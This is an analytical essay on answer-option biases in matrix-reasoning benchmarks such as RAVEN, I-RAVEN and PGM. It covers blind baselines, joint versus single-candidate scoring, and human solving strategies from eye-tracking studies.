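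There is a result of that second kind for RAVEN, although the survey seems to have misreported it. Małkiński and Mańdziuk list a blind version of a network called SCL at 94.2% on RAVEN and 12.2% on I-RAVEN. But *The Scattering Compositional Learner* (2020), which introduced SCL, reports that with the matrix hidden, SCL gets 12.2% on the original RAVEN and CoPINet gets 95.0%. SCL scores each completed matrix separately, so with the matrix hidden it judges each candidate figure alone. It could reach 94.2% only if correct figures generally looked different from wrong ones, but RAVEN's generator uses the same shapes, sizes and colors for both.

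The survey's 94.2% for SCL is also CoPINet's score in the next row, and its 12.2% for I-RAVEN is the score SCL's paper gives for RAVEN. A copying error is the most likely explanation. If so, SCL's true result supports the view that RAVEN's flaw lets a network find the answer by a vote among the candidates. Networks that can compare candidates find the answer almost every time, while those that can't have to guess. SCL's paper does not state whether its researchers retrained the networks after masking the context, but SCL could not have compared candidates either way.

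### Telling a small leak from luck

Someone who guessed on all 14,000 of RAVEN's test problems would get 1,750 right on average, but any one attempt would land somewhat above or below that. The standard error measures the typical size of the deviation. For a chance level p and n problems it is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.125 × 0.875 / 14,000) ≈ 0.0028,

or 0.28 percentage points, which is about 39 problems. Roughly 95% of attempts would land within two standard errors of the average, between 11.9% and 13.1%.

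ResNet's 12.2% on I-RAVEN is about one standard error below chance, which is an ordinary result for guessing. (Małkiński and Mańdziuk give 12.5% elsewhere in the survey, which is exactly chance.) CoPINet's 14.2% is about six standard errors above chance, and guessing would score that high less than once in a billion attempts. ResNet's 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR is about seventeen standard errors above chance.

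This calculation assumes that the repaired datasets have as many test problems as RAVEN, and it covers only sampling error. Training runs of the same network can also score differently because they start from different random weights, and researchers may report the best of several. Picking the best run is unlikely to explain CoPINet's score, though, because the best of 100 guessing runs would typically reach only about 13.2%.

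I-RAVEN's answer sets probably leak a little information about the correct answer. A solver who always eliminated one of the seven distractors and then guessed would score 1/7, or 14.3%, which is about CoPINet's score. Eliminating two distractors would give slightly less than 17.2%, and 22.4% lies between the scores for eliminating three and four.

A small bias would be enough to produce I-RAVEN's leak. If some values were correct slightly more often than others, a solver might tell the right value from the wrong one 52% of the time. It would then get all three attributes right about 14.1% of the time (0.52³).

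Each layout is also worth checking separately, because an overall score can hide a leak that affects only some of the problems. If RAVEN's seven layouts have equal shares of the test set, each has 2,000 problems and a standard error of 0.74 points. Suppose one layout leaked enough for a blind score of 16%, while the other six gave 12.5%. The overall score would be 13.0%, less than two standard errors above chance, but the score for that layout alone would be nearly five standard errors above it.

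### PGM's leak

PGM has 200,000 test problems in each regime, so the standard error is only 0.07 percentage points. A score of 22.4% is more than 130 standard errors above chance, which leaves no doubt that the answer set leaks information about the correct answer.

The source of the shortcut in PGM is less clear. In RAVEN, extra rules make the majorities clearer and the vote easier. In PGM, the number of rules made little difference: Barrett and colleagues' blind network scored 23.6% on problems with one rule, 21.2% with two, 22.1% with three and 23.5% with four. The type of rule mattered more. The next table gives the blind network's scores on single-rule problems, along with those of the Wild Relation Network (WReN), their best network, which sees the matrix.

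| Rule | Blind ResNet | WReN |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 30.1% | 64.7% |
| Consistent union | 28.0% | 60.1% |
| XOR | 20.2% | 53.2% |
| AND | 17.2% | 63.2% |
| Progression | 15.7% | 55.4% |

The blind network may have done better on OR than on AND because it had learned to favor full-looking candidates. The missing panel tends to be full under OR and sparse under AND. That preference can be only part of the explanation, because the network also scored above chance on AND and did almost as well on consistent union as on OR.

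The blind network also did better on rules about lines (27.5%) than on rules about shapes (18.6%), as did WReN (78.3% against 46.2%). Lines may be easier to see, or part of WReN's advantage on them may come from the leak.

The blind network was trained and tested in each of PGM's other regimes, which show whether the leak persists when the rules or values change.

| Regime | Blind ResNet | WReN |
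|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22.4% | 62.6% |
| Interpolation | 18.4% | 64.4% |
| New pairs of triples | 15.0% | 41.9% |
| New rules about line type | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Extrapolation | 14.1% | 17.2% |
| New pairs of attributes | 12.7% | 27.2% |
| New rules about shape color | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| New triples | 11.6% | 19.0% |

Most of the leak disappears when the test differs from the training. The patterns the network learned in PGM seem to be tied to particular rules or values, whereas RAVEN's vote works under any rule. On new triples the network scored 11.6%, about twelve standard errors below chance. That is too far below chance to be luck, so the pattern it learned in training must have led it slightly away from the right answer in the test.

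Barrett and colleagues use these scores as a baseline for WReN. In four regimes (interpolation, new triples, new pairs of triples, and new pairs of attributes), WReN scores far higher than the blind network, and they conclude that a context-blind solution cannot explain how WReN generalizes there. That seems right. In the two regimes with new rules about line type or shape color, the two networks' scores are identical, so WReN's scores there are no evidence that it applied a rule.

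### How a blind network can miss a leak

A chance-level score shows only that one network, trained in one way, found no pattern in the answer sets. SCL's 12.2% on RAVEN is the clearest example, since CoPINet chooses correctly about 95% of the time from the same answer sets. A network may also receive all the candidates together and still fail to learn the pattern. Małkiński and Mańdziuk list a CNN-LSTM, which processes the panels in sequence, at 13.1% on RAVEN, even though it receives the matrix too.

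The training method also affects a blind network's score. Barrett and colleagues trained a second version of their blind ResNet to name the rules in each matrix while choosing an answer, with ten times as much weight on naming the rules. Its score in the neutral regime fell from 22.4% to 13.5%, although the same extra task had raised WReN's accuracy. A blind network can't see the rules it has to name, so most of its training probably went into a task it was unlikely to learn. With so many test problems, 13.5% is still clearly above chance, but anyone who saw only that figure would underestimate the leak by about a factor of ten. On a test set the size of RAVEN's, the score would be less than four standard errors above chance.

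Blind scores are therefore best read as minimum estimates of the leak. This matters most for RAVEN-FAIR, where a solver who could reconstruct the tree behind each answer set would find the correct candidate about 37% of the time, but ResNet scored only 17.2%. On RAVEN with the matrix hidden, CoPINet, which compares candidates, beat ResNet by 22 points, so a network of that kind might find more of RAVEN-FAIR's leak too.

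A small training set could also hide a leak. Each PGM regime has nearly thirty times as many training problems as RAVEN, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk note that the accuracy of matrix-solving networks falls rapidly as the training set shrinks. A network that could learn a weak pattern from a million answer sets may miss it with only 42,000. PGM's higher blind score therefore does not by itself prove that its options are worse than RAVEN-FAIR's.

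One precaution is to run the blind network on the original RAVEN first. If it misses the leak there, its failure on a new dataset is very weak evidence that the new dataset has no leak. Another is to examine how the program makes the distractors, as Yang and colleagues did with RAVEN's source code. The case for I-RAVEN rests on more than its blind scores, because with three varying attributes the program could have started from any of the eight candidates. Counting votes directly needs no training, but it detects only the pattern that the researcher thought to count.

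A blind test cannot detect shortcuts that use the matrix in an unintended way. One such shortcut is to reject every candidate with a value that does not appear in the matrix. Another is to ignore the rows and count values across the eight context panels, which works in the running example. Shape 3, size 1 and color 7 each appear twice, while the other shapes, sizes and colors each appear three times. Choosing the values that appear twice gives (3,1,7), the correct answer. It is debatable whether this counts as finding a rule.

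### Whether a model with the matrix uses the leak

The blind score describes the answer set, but it doesn't establish how a different network that sees the matrix chooses its answers. In *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) still cite RAVEN's blind scores as a reason for caution. They claim only what the evidence supports, which is that the scores suggest high accuracy can arise from biases in the answer set.

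CoPINet scores 91.4% on RAVEN with the matrix visible and 94.2% with it hidden. These scores suggest that it relied on the candidates even when it could see the matrix, but its much lower score on I-RAVEN with the matrix visible is better evidence. The RAVEN scores alone don't rule out the unlikely possibility that it reasoned when the matrix was visible and counted only when it was hidden.

When the leak is smaller, the blind score can replace the chance level as the baseline. Suppose that WReN solves some share r of PGM's neutral problems by finding the rule and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy of 62.6% then implies

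r + (1 − r) × 0.125 = 0.626,

which makes r about 57%. If it does as well as the blind network on the problems it can't solve, 0.224 takes the place of 0.125 and r falls to about 52%. Under these assumptions, the leak accounts for about five of WReN's percentage points. The same correction leaves nothing of CoPINet's score on RAVEN, because the blind version scored higher.

This correction can be much too small if a network combines partial reasoning with a partial leak. If I-RAVEN's answer set for the running example revealed only the correct color, a blind solver would have four candidates left and score 25%. A solver who saw the matrix and found only the shape and size rules, without the leak, would have two left and score 50%. A solver with both the leak and those two rules would always be right. A researcher using the blind score as the baseline would wrongly conclude that this solver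 had found all three rules in every problem.

A network can benefit from RAVEN's vote only if it can compare the candidates. Odouard and Mitchell studied two networks, SCL and MRNet, that score each candidate separately. They judged that the bias therefore did not affect either one, so they trained and tested both on five of the original RAVEN's seven layouts. SCL solved 89% of 10,000 test problems and MRNet solved 73%, on answer sets that CoPINet can solve almost perfectly with the matrix hidden.

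## Scoring candidates together or one at a time

CoPINet receives all the candidates together, so it can find RAVEN's correct answers by choosing the candidate with the most common attribute values. SCL can't use this shortcut because it receives only one candidate at a time. Benny, Pekar and Wolf (2020) point out in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning* that researchers had been comparing networks without distinguishing between these two kinds.

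In joint scoring, a candidate's score may depend on all the other candidates:

sᵢ = f(matrix, candidate 1, candidate 2, …, candidate 8)

In single-candidate scoring, it depends only on the matrix and the candidate itself:

sᵢ = f(matrix, candidate i)

Benny and colleagues give an example of an answer set that gives away the correct answer. An exam asks for the date and place of publication of the Declaration of the Rights of Man. The options are August 1789 in France, November 1789 in France, August 1784 in France, and August 1789 in Italy. August, 1789 and France each appear in three of the four options, so a student who knows no history can still find the right answer by choosing the option that combines them. A student who sees only one option and has to judge how likely it is to be correct can't use this shortcut, because there are no other options to compare it with.

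The same reasoning applies to matrices. In the RAVEN-style answer set for the running example, five candidates have the shape of (3,1,7), six have its size and six have its color, which gives it 17 votes. In I-RAVEN's set, the same figure gets 12. A single-candidate score must be the same in both cases, because the matrix and the figure are the same, so it cannot depend on the vote.

Single-candidate scoring doesn't prevent shortcuts that need no second candidate, such as rejecting values that appear nowhere in the matrix.

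### How CoPINet compares candidates

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting*, designed CoPINet specifically to compare candidates. The network puts each candidate into the empty cell, which gives eight completed matrices, and describes each one with a list of numbers called features. Its contrast module then subtracts a summary of all eight:

contrast(Fᵢ) = Fᵢ − h(F₁ + F₂ + … + F₈)

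Here Fᵢ stands for the features of the matrix completed with candidate i, and h is a small learned layer that extracts what the eight completed matrices have in common. The remainder describes how candidate i differs from the rest. The network can repeat this step several times before turning the result into a score.

The sum inside the module can act as a vote count. Suppose there is one feature for each attribute value, equal to 1 if the candidate has that value and 0 if it doesn't, and that h divides by eight. In the RAVEN-style set, the sum for shape 3 is 5, so a candidate with that shape keeps a remainder of 1 − 5/8 = 3/8. Shape 4 appears once, so the candidate with that shape keeps 7/8. The table gives the total remainder for the correct answer and for one distractor of each kind.

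| Candidate | Shape | Size | Color | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1,7), correct | 3/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 | 7/8 |
| (4,1,7) | 7/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 | 11/8 |
| (3,2,7) | 3/8 | 7/8 | 2/8 | 12/8 |
| (3,1,5) | 3/8 | 2/8 | 7/8 | 12/8 |

The network only has to pick the candidate with the smallest remainder. In I-RAVEN's set, every value appears four times, so all eight candidates total 12/8 and the method fails. CoPINet's learned features are less tidy than these, but it could still learn the vote.

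Removing only the contrast module from one version of CoPINet cut its accuracy on RAVEN from 86.2% to 20.8%. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that contrast is crucial to machine reasoning. RAVEN's flaw suggests a simpler explanation: the module let the network compare the candidates and pick the one with the most common attribute values.

Two other results in their paper fit this explanation. CoPINet scored 95.1% on problems with a single central object and more than 99% on those with one object in each half of the panel. People scored 95.5% on the single-object problems, but only 86.4% and 81.8% on the two split layouts. The extra attributes in a split layout make the vote clearer, but they also give people more rules to find. Zhang and colleagues instead credited the contrast module with handling images made of several parts efficiently.

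CoPINet also seemed to learn RAVEN very quickly. After training on 658 problems, it got 44.5% of RAVEN's test problems right. On PGM, it scored 15.5% after 1,172 training problems and 32.4% after 75,000. A method that works under every rule should need few examples, though PGM may be harder to learn for other reasons.

CoPINet's score falls from 91.4% to 46.1% on I-RAVEN, according to Małkiński and Mańdziuk. The advantage of the split layouts also mostly disappears. *The Scattering Compositional Learner* lists CoPINet at 54.4% for a single object and at 56.8% and 55.6% for the two split layouts. I-RAVEN's candidates differ in only three attributes even when the problem has six rules, so the extra rules don't help a voter or add much work for a solver.

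Zhang and colleagues also wanted the scores not to depend on the order of the candidates, and CoPINet achieves this because a sum is the same in any order. They suspected WReN, Barrett and colleagues' network, of exploiting position. When they removed the tags that mark each panel's position, WReN's accuracy on PGM fell from 77.9% to 49.1%. This drop is weak evidence of a shortcut, because WReN adds up its results over all pairs of panels and, without the tags, has no information about which panels form a row.

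### How SCL and MRNet judge one candidate

SCL also makes eight completed copies of the matrix, but it scores each copy without using the others. Softmax then turns the eight scores into probabilities.

Within one copy, SCL describes each panel with 80 numbers. It passes the first number from all nine panels to a small network that looks for a relationship among them, then does the same with the second number, the third and so on. The researchers found that one of the learned numbers tracked an object's size almost exactly. In the running example, if a number equaled the size, the candidate (3,1,7) would give rows of 5, 5, 5, then 3, 3, 3, then 1, 1, 1. The candidate (3,2,7) would make the last row 1, 1, 2, breaking the pattern.

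The same small network examines all 80 groups, so it has to recognize a relationship in any attribute, such as size or color. When the researchers gave each group a separate network, accuracy on I-RAVEN fell from 95.0% to 12.3%.

MRNet, which Benny and colleagues designed, relies on comparison too, but it compares the rows of one completed matrix. For each row, it computes a list of numbers that describes how the three panels relate. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the corresponding entries for the three rows, it calculates

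(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₁)².

The result is small when all three rows follow the same pattern, as they should when the candidate is correct. MRNet repeats the calculation for the columns and runs both at three image resolutions, because some rules are easier to detect in a coarse view and others in a detailed one. When Benny and colleagues replaced the squared differences with a simple sum, accuracy on RAVEN-FAIR fell from 86.8% to 79.5%.

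Neither SCL nor MRNet loses accuracy on the repaired options. SCL scores 91.6% on RAVEN and 95.0% on I-RAVEN, while MRNet scores 84.0% on RAVEN and 86.8% on RAVEN-FAIR. SCL and CoPINet score almost the same on RAVEN but differ by 49 points on I-RAVEN. Małkiński and Mańdziuk count 137,286 adjustable weights in SCL and about 1.7 million in CoPINet, so size does not explain SCL's advantage.

### Switching the comparison on and off

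SCL and CoPINet differ in many ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of joint scoring. Benny and colleagues provide a better test by comparing joint and single-candidate versions of the same network. They removed CoPINet's contrast module and added a similar one to MRNet. LEN normally uses an overview of all sixteen panels, and they restricted that overview to the eight context panels. They also built one version of ResNet that takes in all sixteen panels at once and another that takes the context panels with one candidate and runs eight times per problem.

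| Network | RAVEN, single | RAVEN, joint | RAVEN-FAIR, single | RAVEN-FAIR, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | 18.4% | 91.4% | 36.5% | 50.6% |
| LEN | 29.9% | 72.9% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| ResNet | 40.4% | 72.5% | 58.4% | 24.5% |
| MRNet | 84.0% | 96.6% | 86.8% | 88.4% |

(Their discussion gives 40.4% for the joint ResNet on RAVEN-FAIR, but both of the tables that report this result have 24.5%.)

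On RAVEN, joint scoring raises every network's accuracy, by 13 to 73 points. On RAVEN-FAIR, it barely changes accuracy for LEN and MRNet, raises CoPINet's by 14 points and lowers ResNet's by 34. If comparing candidates mainly helped networks reason, the benefit should not depend so heavily on how the program made the distractors.

MRNet's 96.6% is the highest RAVEN score in the table, but about 13 points of it come from adding the contrast module, which adds less than 2 points on RAVEN-FAIR. The 84.0% it scores on RAVEN without the module is a better guide to what MRNet can do.

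CoPINet's 14-point gain on RAVEN-FAIR is harder to interpret. The contrast module also adds about 14 points on PGM, raising accuracy from 42.7% to 56.4%. Comparing candidates may help the network reason, but both datasets leak some information about the answer, and the gains may come from that. Testing CoPINet with and without the module on I-RAVEN, which leaks much less, would help settle the question.

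ResNet's worse result with joint scoring has more to do with its design than with joint scoring itself. Benny and colleagues note that the joint version has to process all eight candidates in one pass without extra capacity, and that reordering the candidates can change its answer. It also did worse than the single-candidate version on PGM, scoring 41.1% against 48.9%.

### Why separate scores rise on the repaired options

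All four networks do better on RAVEN-FAIR than on RAVEN when they score candidates separately. Networks that score this way can't use a majority vote among the candidates on either dataset, and the matrices are the same, so the improvement must come from the new distractors.

Benny and colleagues tested how much distractors matter by making two more versions of RAVEN with random distractors. In one version, the distractors came from the same layout as the correct answer, and in the other they could come from any layout. The single-candidate ResNet's accuracy rose as the distractors became less like the answer.

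| Distractors | ResNet, single-candidate scoring |
|---|---|
| RAVEN | 40.4% |
| RAVEN-FAIR | 58.4% |
| Random, same layout | 82.9% |
| Random, any layout | 94.4% |

In the running example, a solver who found only the color rule would have a 17% chance of guessing right from the RAVEN-style set and a 25% chance from I-RAVEN's. If the distractors were random and each matched the correct color one time in ten, the chance would be

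(1 − 0.9⁸) / (8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71.

One rule out of three would then be enough to score 71%. Benny and colleagues conclude that random distractors are a bad design, even though a network that sees only the candidates scores close to chance on both random versions.

The weaker networks gained most from RAVEN-FAIR's easier distractors. LEN, ResNet and CoPINet without its contrast module each gained 18 to 21 points, but MRNet gained less than 3. Kwiatkowski and Krawiec's comparison showed the same pattern, probably because the best networks make fewer of the small errors that lead to choosing a near miss. Benny and colleagues trained each network separately on each dataset, so differences in training may also have contributed.

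Easier distractors are therefore enough to explain SCL's rise from 91.6% to 95.0%, and the rise isn't a sign that SCL reasons better on I-RAVEN. CoPINet lost 45 points even though the new options should have been easier, so its fall probably understates how much it relied on the vote.

The original RAVEN is still a reasonable test for a network that scores candidates separately, as Odouard and Mitchell judged. It is also slightly harder for such a network than its replacements are.

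### The case for comparing

To support CoPINet's design, Zhang and colleagues cite research in psychology and education which found that people learn a new concept more easily when they can compare examples with cases that don't fit. Comparing two cases helps people see how their parts correspond, and what they learn transfers better to new problems. Małkiński and Mańdziuk also report that cognitive research treats comparing right and wrong answers as a key part of adaptive problem solving. People who take Raven's test can also see all the options, so a network that is shown only one at a time has a different task from theirs.

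Comparing candidates can also help without revealing the answer. A solver may have several reasonable ideas about the missing figure, and the options show which of them the test-maker had in mind. They also show which features to concentrate on. If all eight candidates are the same size, for example, the solver doesn't need to work out the size rule.

However, much of the psychological research that Zhang and colleagues cite concerns learning, when a teacher can say which examples are right. A network can benefit from that kind of contrast during training and still score candidates separately in the test. SCL's training loss, for example, depends on the gap between the correct candidate's score and the distractors' scores, but SCL computes each score from one completed matrix. CoPINet also has a contrast loss, which operates only during training. Replacing that loss with ordinary cross-entropy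 lowers CoPINet's score on RAVEN by about 4 points, while removing the contrast module lowers it by 65.

Benny and colleagues recommend single-candidate scoring because it tests more directly whether a network can infer the pattern from the matrix. That is a good reason to prefer it for measuring reasoning. Joint scoring is also defensible if the options are balanced, because the network then cannot identify the answer by comparing them. But eight candidates can be fully balanced, with a near miss for every rule, only when a problem has three rules or fewer, and many RAVEN problems have more. Scoring candidates separately prevents the network from using the vote, regardless of the number of rules.

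### Picking the highest score is still a forced choice

Even when a network scores each candidate separately, the last step is to pick the highest of the eight scores. This step cannot reintroduce the vote, but it can hide inaccurate scores. Suppose each score is the network's estimate of the probability that the candidate is correct. A network that gives the correct candidate 2% and every distractor 1% has in effect rejected all eight, yet it gets full credit. It would also get full credit for giving the correct candidate 97% and every distractor 96%.

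Mistakes that affect all the candidates equally also go unnoticed. In I-RAVEN problems with six rules, the eight candidates share the correct values of three attributes. A network that has the rule for one of those attributes wrong may give every candidate a lower score, but it can still rank the same candidate first.

Accept-or-reject scoring is stricter, because the solver must accept the correct candidate and reject all seven distractors to pass a problem. Benny and colleagues mention that a network that judges candidates separately might accept several or none, which allows more than one measure of success. They report only forced-choice results so that they can compare these networks with ones that score candidates jointly.

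Partial solutions score very differently under the two measures. The next table assumes a solver who accepts every candidate in I-RAVEN's set that fits the rules found so far, and guesses among them when forced to choose one.

| Rules found | Candidates accepted | Forced-choice accuracy | Accept-or-reject accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 0% |
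| 0 | 8 | 12.5% | 0% |

Guessing also succeeds less often when candidates are scored one at a time. Tossing a coin for each of the eight candidates would get all eight right in 1 of 256 problems, or 0.4% of the time. The best strategy for independent guesses, accepting each candidate with probability 1/8, succeeds 4.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing in a forced choice.

Scores should count whole problems, not individual judgments. A solver that rejects every candidate judges 87.5% of them correctly, because seven of every eight are wrong, but solves no problems. A solver that always finds two of I-RAVEN's three rules and accepts both remaining candidates has the same accuracy per candidate and also solves no problems.

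Even a high accuracy per candidate can mean many failed problems. If a solver judges each candidate correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all eight right in

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66,

or 66% of problems. To solve 95% of them, it would need to be right about 99.4% of the candidates.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because one missed rule can lead a solver to accept several distractors. At 95% accuracy per candidate, a solver makes an average of 0.4 errors per problem. If no problem had more than one error, 40% would contain one and the solver would succeed on the other 60%. If the errors came eight at a time, they would affect only 5% of problems and the solver would succeed on 95%. Researchers who use this method should therefore report the share of problems solved outright, along with how often the solver accepts correct candidates and how often it accepts distractors.

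### Why training gives the correct candidate more weight

The seven-to-one imbalance also causes trouble in training. MRNet produces a probability p that a candidate is correct. The usual loss for this kind of output is −ln p for a correct candidate and −ln(1 − p) for a distractor. If an untrained network gives every candidate the same p, its loss for one problem is

−ln p − 7 ln(1 − p).

The loss is 5.55 when p is 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 3.01 when p is 1/8. The network can therefore cut its loss by almost half by lowering p to 1/8 for every candidate, without learning anything about matrices.

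Benny and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the correct candidate's loss by seven. The loss for a uniform p becomes −7 ln p − 7 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, so a general tendency to reject no longer lowers the loss. When they trained MRNet without the extra weight, its single-candidate accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.6% on PGM and from 86.8% to 83.4% on RAVEN-FAIR. These are forced-choice scores, which depend on how the network ranks the candidates, so the weighting improved the ranking as well as changing how readily the network accepts candidates.

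However, the weighting pushes a candidate's output above its probability of being correct. Suppose the network has narrowed a problem down to two candidates, each with an even chance of being correct. Ordinary training would push both outputs toward 0.5, but the extra weight pushes them toward 7/8. With a cutoff of 0.5, the network would accept both and fail the problem. Using MRNet for accept-or-reject scoring would require correcting for this, for example by choosing the cutoff on the validation problems.

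SCL's training avoids the imbalance because softmax uses only the differences between scores. For the same reason, training doesn't make a score of 5 mean the same thing in every problem, so SCL's scores are a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a candidate. SCL would need a different loss or further training before a fixed cutoff made sense.

### Networks that produce the missing panel

Another way to prevent comparison is to have the network generate the missing panel itself. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe several networks that do this. One learns to generate images and choose answers at the same time. Another uses an image generator already trained on real-world pictures. A third, PrAE, estimates the attributes of each context panel, infers the rules with a separate logical component, and applies them to work out the answer.

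A produced panel is difficult to mark because many pictures can be correct. In RAVEN, for instance, rotation is only noise, and if a rule fixes the number of objects but not their positions, the objects can go anywhere in the grid. Shi, Li and Xue (2025), in *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning*, therefore compare a produced panel with the candidates and count it as correct if it is closer to the right answer than to any distractor.

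This is a form of single-candidate scoring, because each candidate's score is its closeness to the same predicted panel. It rules out the vote, but it is still a forced choice. A flawed prediction can still lead to the right answer if every distractor is further from it than the correct panel is, and a nearly perfect prediction can lead to the wrong answer if a distractor shares its one mistake.

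Shi and colleagues compared networks of this type on the original RAVEN, training them without labels for rules or attributes. Their own network, UCGS-T, scored 64.6%, and the next best, RAISE, scored 54.5%. PrAE scored only 13.6%, although it had scored 65.0% in earlier work that gave it information about the rules during training. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that UCGS-T is less accurate than the best networks that select an answer.

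SCL, which cannot use the vote either, scores 91.6% on the same dataset. Recognizing a correct panel may be easier than producing one. SCL also trains on RAVEN's distractors, which can help it distinguish panels with small differences. UCGS-T trains only to predict the missing panel, and it trains on PGM at the same time.

A test without candidates would need another way to mark answers. The program that generates a matrix has the rules for that matrix, so it could accept any panel the network produces that satisfies all of them. It would first have to reliably identify the shapes, sizes and colors in the network's picture, which may be blurred or contain objects outside RAVEN's categories.

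## What tests for people show about answer options

People taking matrix tests can use the options too, and since the 1970s psychologists have studied how they do it. *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* (von Gugelberg, 2026) describes early studies by Richard Snow, who recorded people's eye movements during Raven's test and then asked how they had solved the problems. Some worked out what the missing figure should look like and then searched the options for it, a strategy Snow later named constructive matching. Others went back and forth between the matrix and the options and discarded the ones that didn't fit, which psychologists call response elimination.

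In the running example, with I-RAVEN's options, someone using constructive matching infers all three rules, works out that the answer is (3,1,7), and looks for it among the options. Someone using elimination might start with (7,2,5) and discard it because neither shape 7 nor size 2 appears in the matrix. Later researchers identified a mixture of the two, isolate-and-eliminate, in which the solver finds one rule, discards every option that breaks it, and returns to the matrix for the next rule. In this example, the size rule removes four options, the color rule two more, and the shape rule the last distractor.

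### What eye movements show

Eye-tracking studies use three main measures to tell the strategies apart. The first, the toggle rate, is the number of times a person's gaze switches between the matrix and the options, divided by the time spent on the problem. The second is the share of that time spent looking at the matrix. The third is how far into the problem the person first looks at the options. Constructive matching should produce a low toggle rate, a large share of time on the matrix and a late first look at the options.

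von Gugelberg and Troche (2025), in *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures*, gave Raven's Advanced test to 210 people and based their main analysis on the 164 who finished all 36 problems. von Gugelberg tested 300 people on a similar test called Figural Matrices. The table shows how each measure correlates with reasoning ability, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

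| Measure | Raven's Advanced | Figural Matrices | Earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle rate | −0.67 | −0.44 | −0.18 to −0.68 |
| Share of time on the matrix | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.26 to 0.73 |
| Lateness of first look at the options | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.35 to 0.70 |

The figures for Raven's Advanced are higher partly because they come from a statistical model that filters out measurement error. The two recent studies probably share many participants, since they report the same ethics approval and similar recruitment, so they are not independent evidence. Still, in every study in the table, people who reason well show more signs of constructive matching. Ability may determine the strategy, since people who can work out the answer have less need to consult the options, so these results don't prove that the strategy raises scores.

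### Children, harder problems and later problems

In *The Development of Relational Reasoning*, Niebaum and Munakata (2023) tracked the eye movements of adults and two groups of children as each participant worked on 24 problems. The adults' problems came from Raven's Advanced test and were harder than the children's, so only the two groups of children can be compared directly.

| | Six-year-olds | Nine-year-olds | Adults |
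|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 38 | 43 | 51 |
| Problems solved | 34% | 75% | 51% |
| Problems on which they scanned a whole row or column | 29% | 58% | 78% |
| Time before first look at the options | 2.2 s | 3.9 s | 8.0 s |
| Toggles per second | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Correlation between score and time before first look | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Constructive matching increased between the ages of six and nine and was associated with higher scores at every age. Niebaum and Munakata found that six-year-olds who toggled at a higher rate had lower scores (a correlation of −0.67). An earlier study had suggested that elimination might suit younger children, because high-scoring five- and six-year-olds toggled more times than low-scoring ones. But that study used the number of toggles, and children who spend longer on a problem have more time to toggle.

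Eleven of the six-year-olds scored below the chance level of 12.5%. They chose copies of figures already in the matrix more often than chance would predict, so they weren't guessing at random. A distractor that repeats a visible figure therefore attracts a particular kind of mistake, which can help a test designer understand why someone failed.

Psychologists disagree about what people do when problems get harder. One view is that constructive matching requires holding several rules in mind, so people fall back on elimination when working memory is full. Some studies have found this shift and others the opposite. Niebaum and Munakata found signs of both strategies. On harder problems, nine-year-olds and adults waited longer before looking at the options, but they also switched between the problem and the options more times in total.

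Problems in Raven's Advanced test get harder as the test goes on, so it is difficult to tell whether a change in behavior comes from the harder problems or from practice on the earlier ones. Von Gugelberg and Troche found that toward the end, people toggled less often between the matrix and the options and spent a slightly larger share of their time on the matrix, which suggests more constructive matching. But people also looked at the options earlier in each problem, which suggests the opposite.

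The difficulty of the Figural Matrices problems goes up and down during the test, so von Gugelberg could estimate the effects of difficulty and position separately. On an average problem, people first looked at the options about 41% of the way through. On a problem one standard deviation harder, they looked about 4 percentage points sooner, yet they toggled about 10% less often and spent slightly more of their time on the matrix. For every ten problems further into the test, the first look came about 2 percentage points later. The earlier looks toward the end of Raven's Advanced test are therefore more likely to come from its harder problems than from practice.

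An early look at the options followed by a long study of the matrix isn't typical of either strategy. People may glance at the options to learn what kind of answer a hard problem needs, then work it out. If so, the first look is a poor measure of elimination on hard problems. Working memory had no overall effect on any of the three measures, which counts against the idea that people have to eliminate options when their working memory is full, but von Gugelberg measured it with a single task and describes the study as exploratory.

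### How far counting could take someone

Elimination can weaken a test even though it uses the matrix. *Reducing response elimination strategies enhances the construct validity of figural matrices* (Arendasy and Sommer, 2013), a study of 418 people, found that elimination made matrix scores a weaker measure of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Pallentin and colleagues report the share of problems in several tests for which counting, the human version of the vote, gives the correct answer with the matrix hidden.

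| Test | Problems that counting solves |
|---|---|
| Bochum Matrices Test Advanced | 35% |
| Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices | About 50% |
| A German test for intellectual giftedness | 60% |
| Naglieri Nonverbal Ability Test | 70% |
| Wiener Matrizen-Test | 75% |

In the giftedness test, counting also narrows another 15% of the problems to a choice between two options.

Raven's Advanced test has 36 problems. Someone who solved half of them by counting features in the answer options and guessed on the other 18 would get about two more right, for a total of about 20. The 164 people in von Gugelberg and Troche's main analysis averaged 20.65, so a person could get close to the average score without looking at a matrix.

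That calculation shows what the options make possible, not what people do. Those 164 people clearly used the matrices, since the better reasoners spent more of their time looking at them.

### Balancing the options

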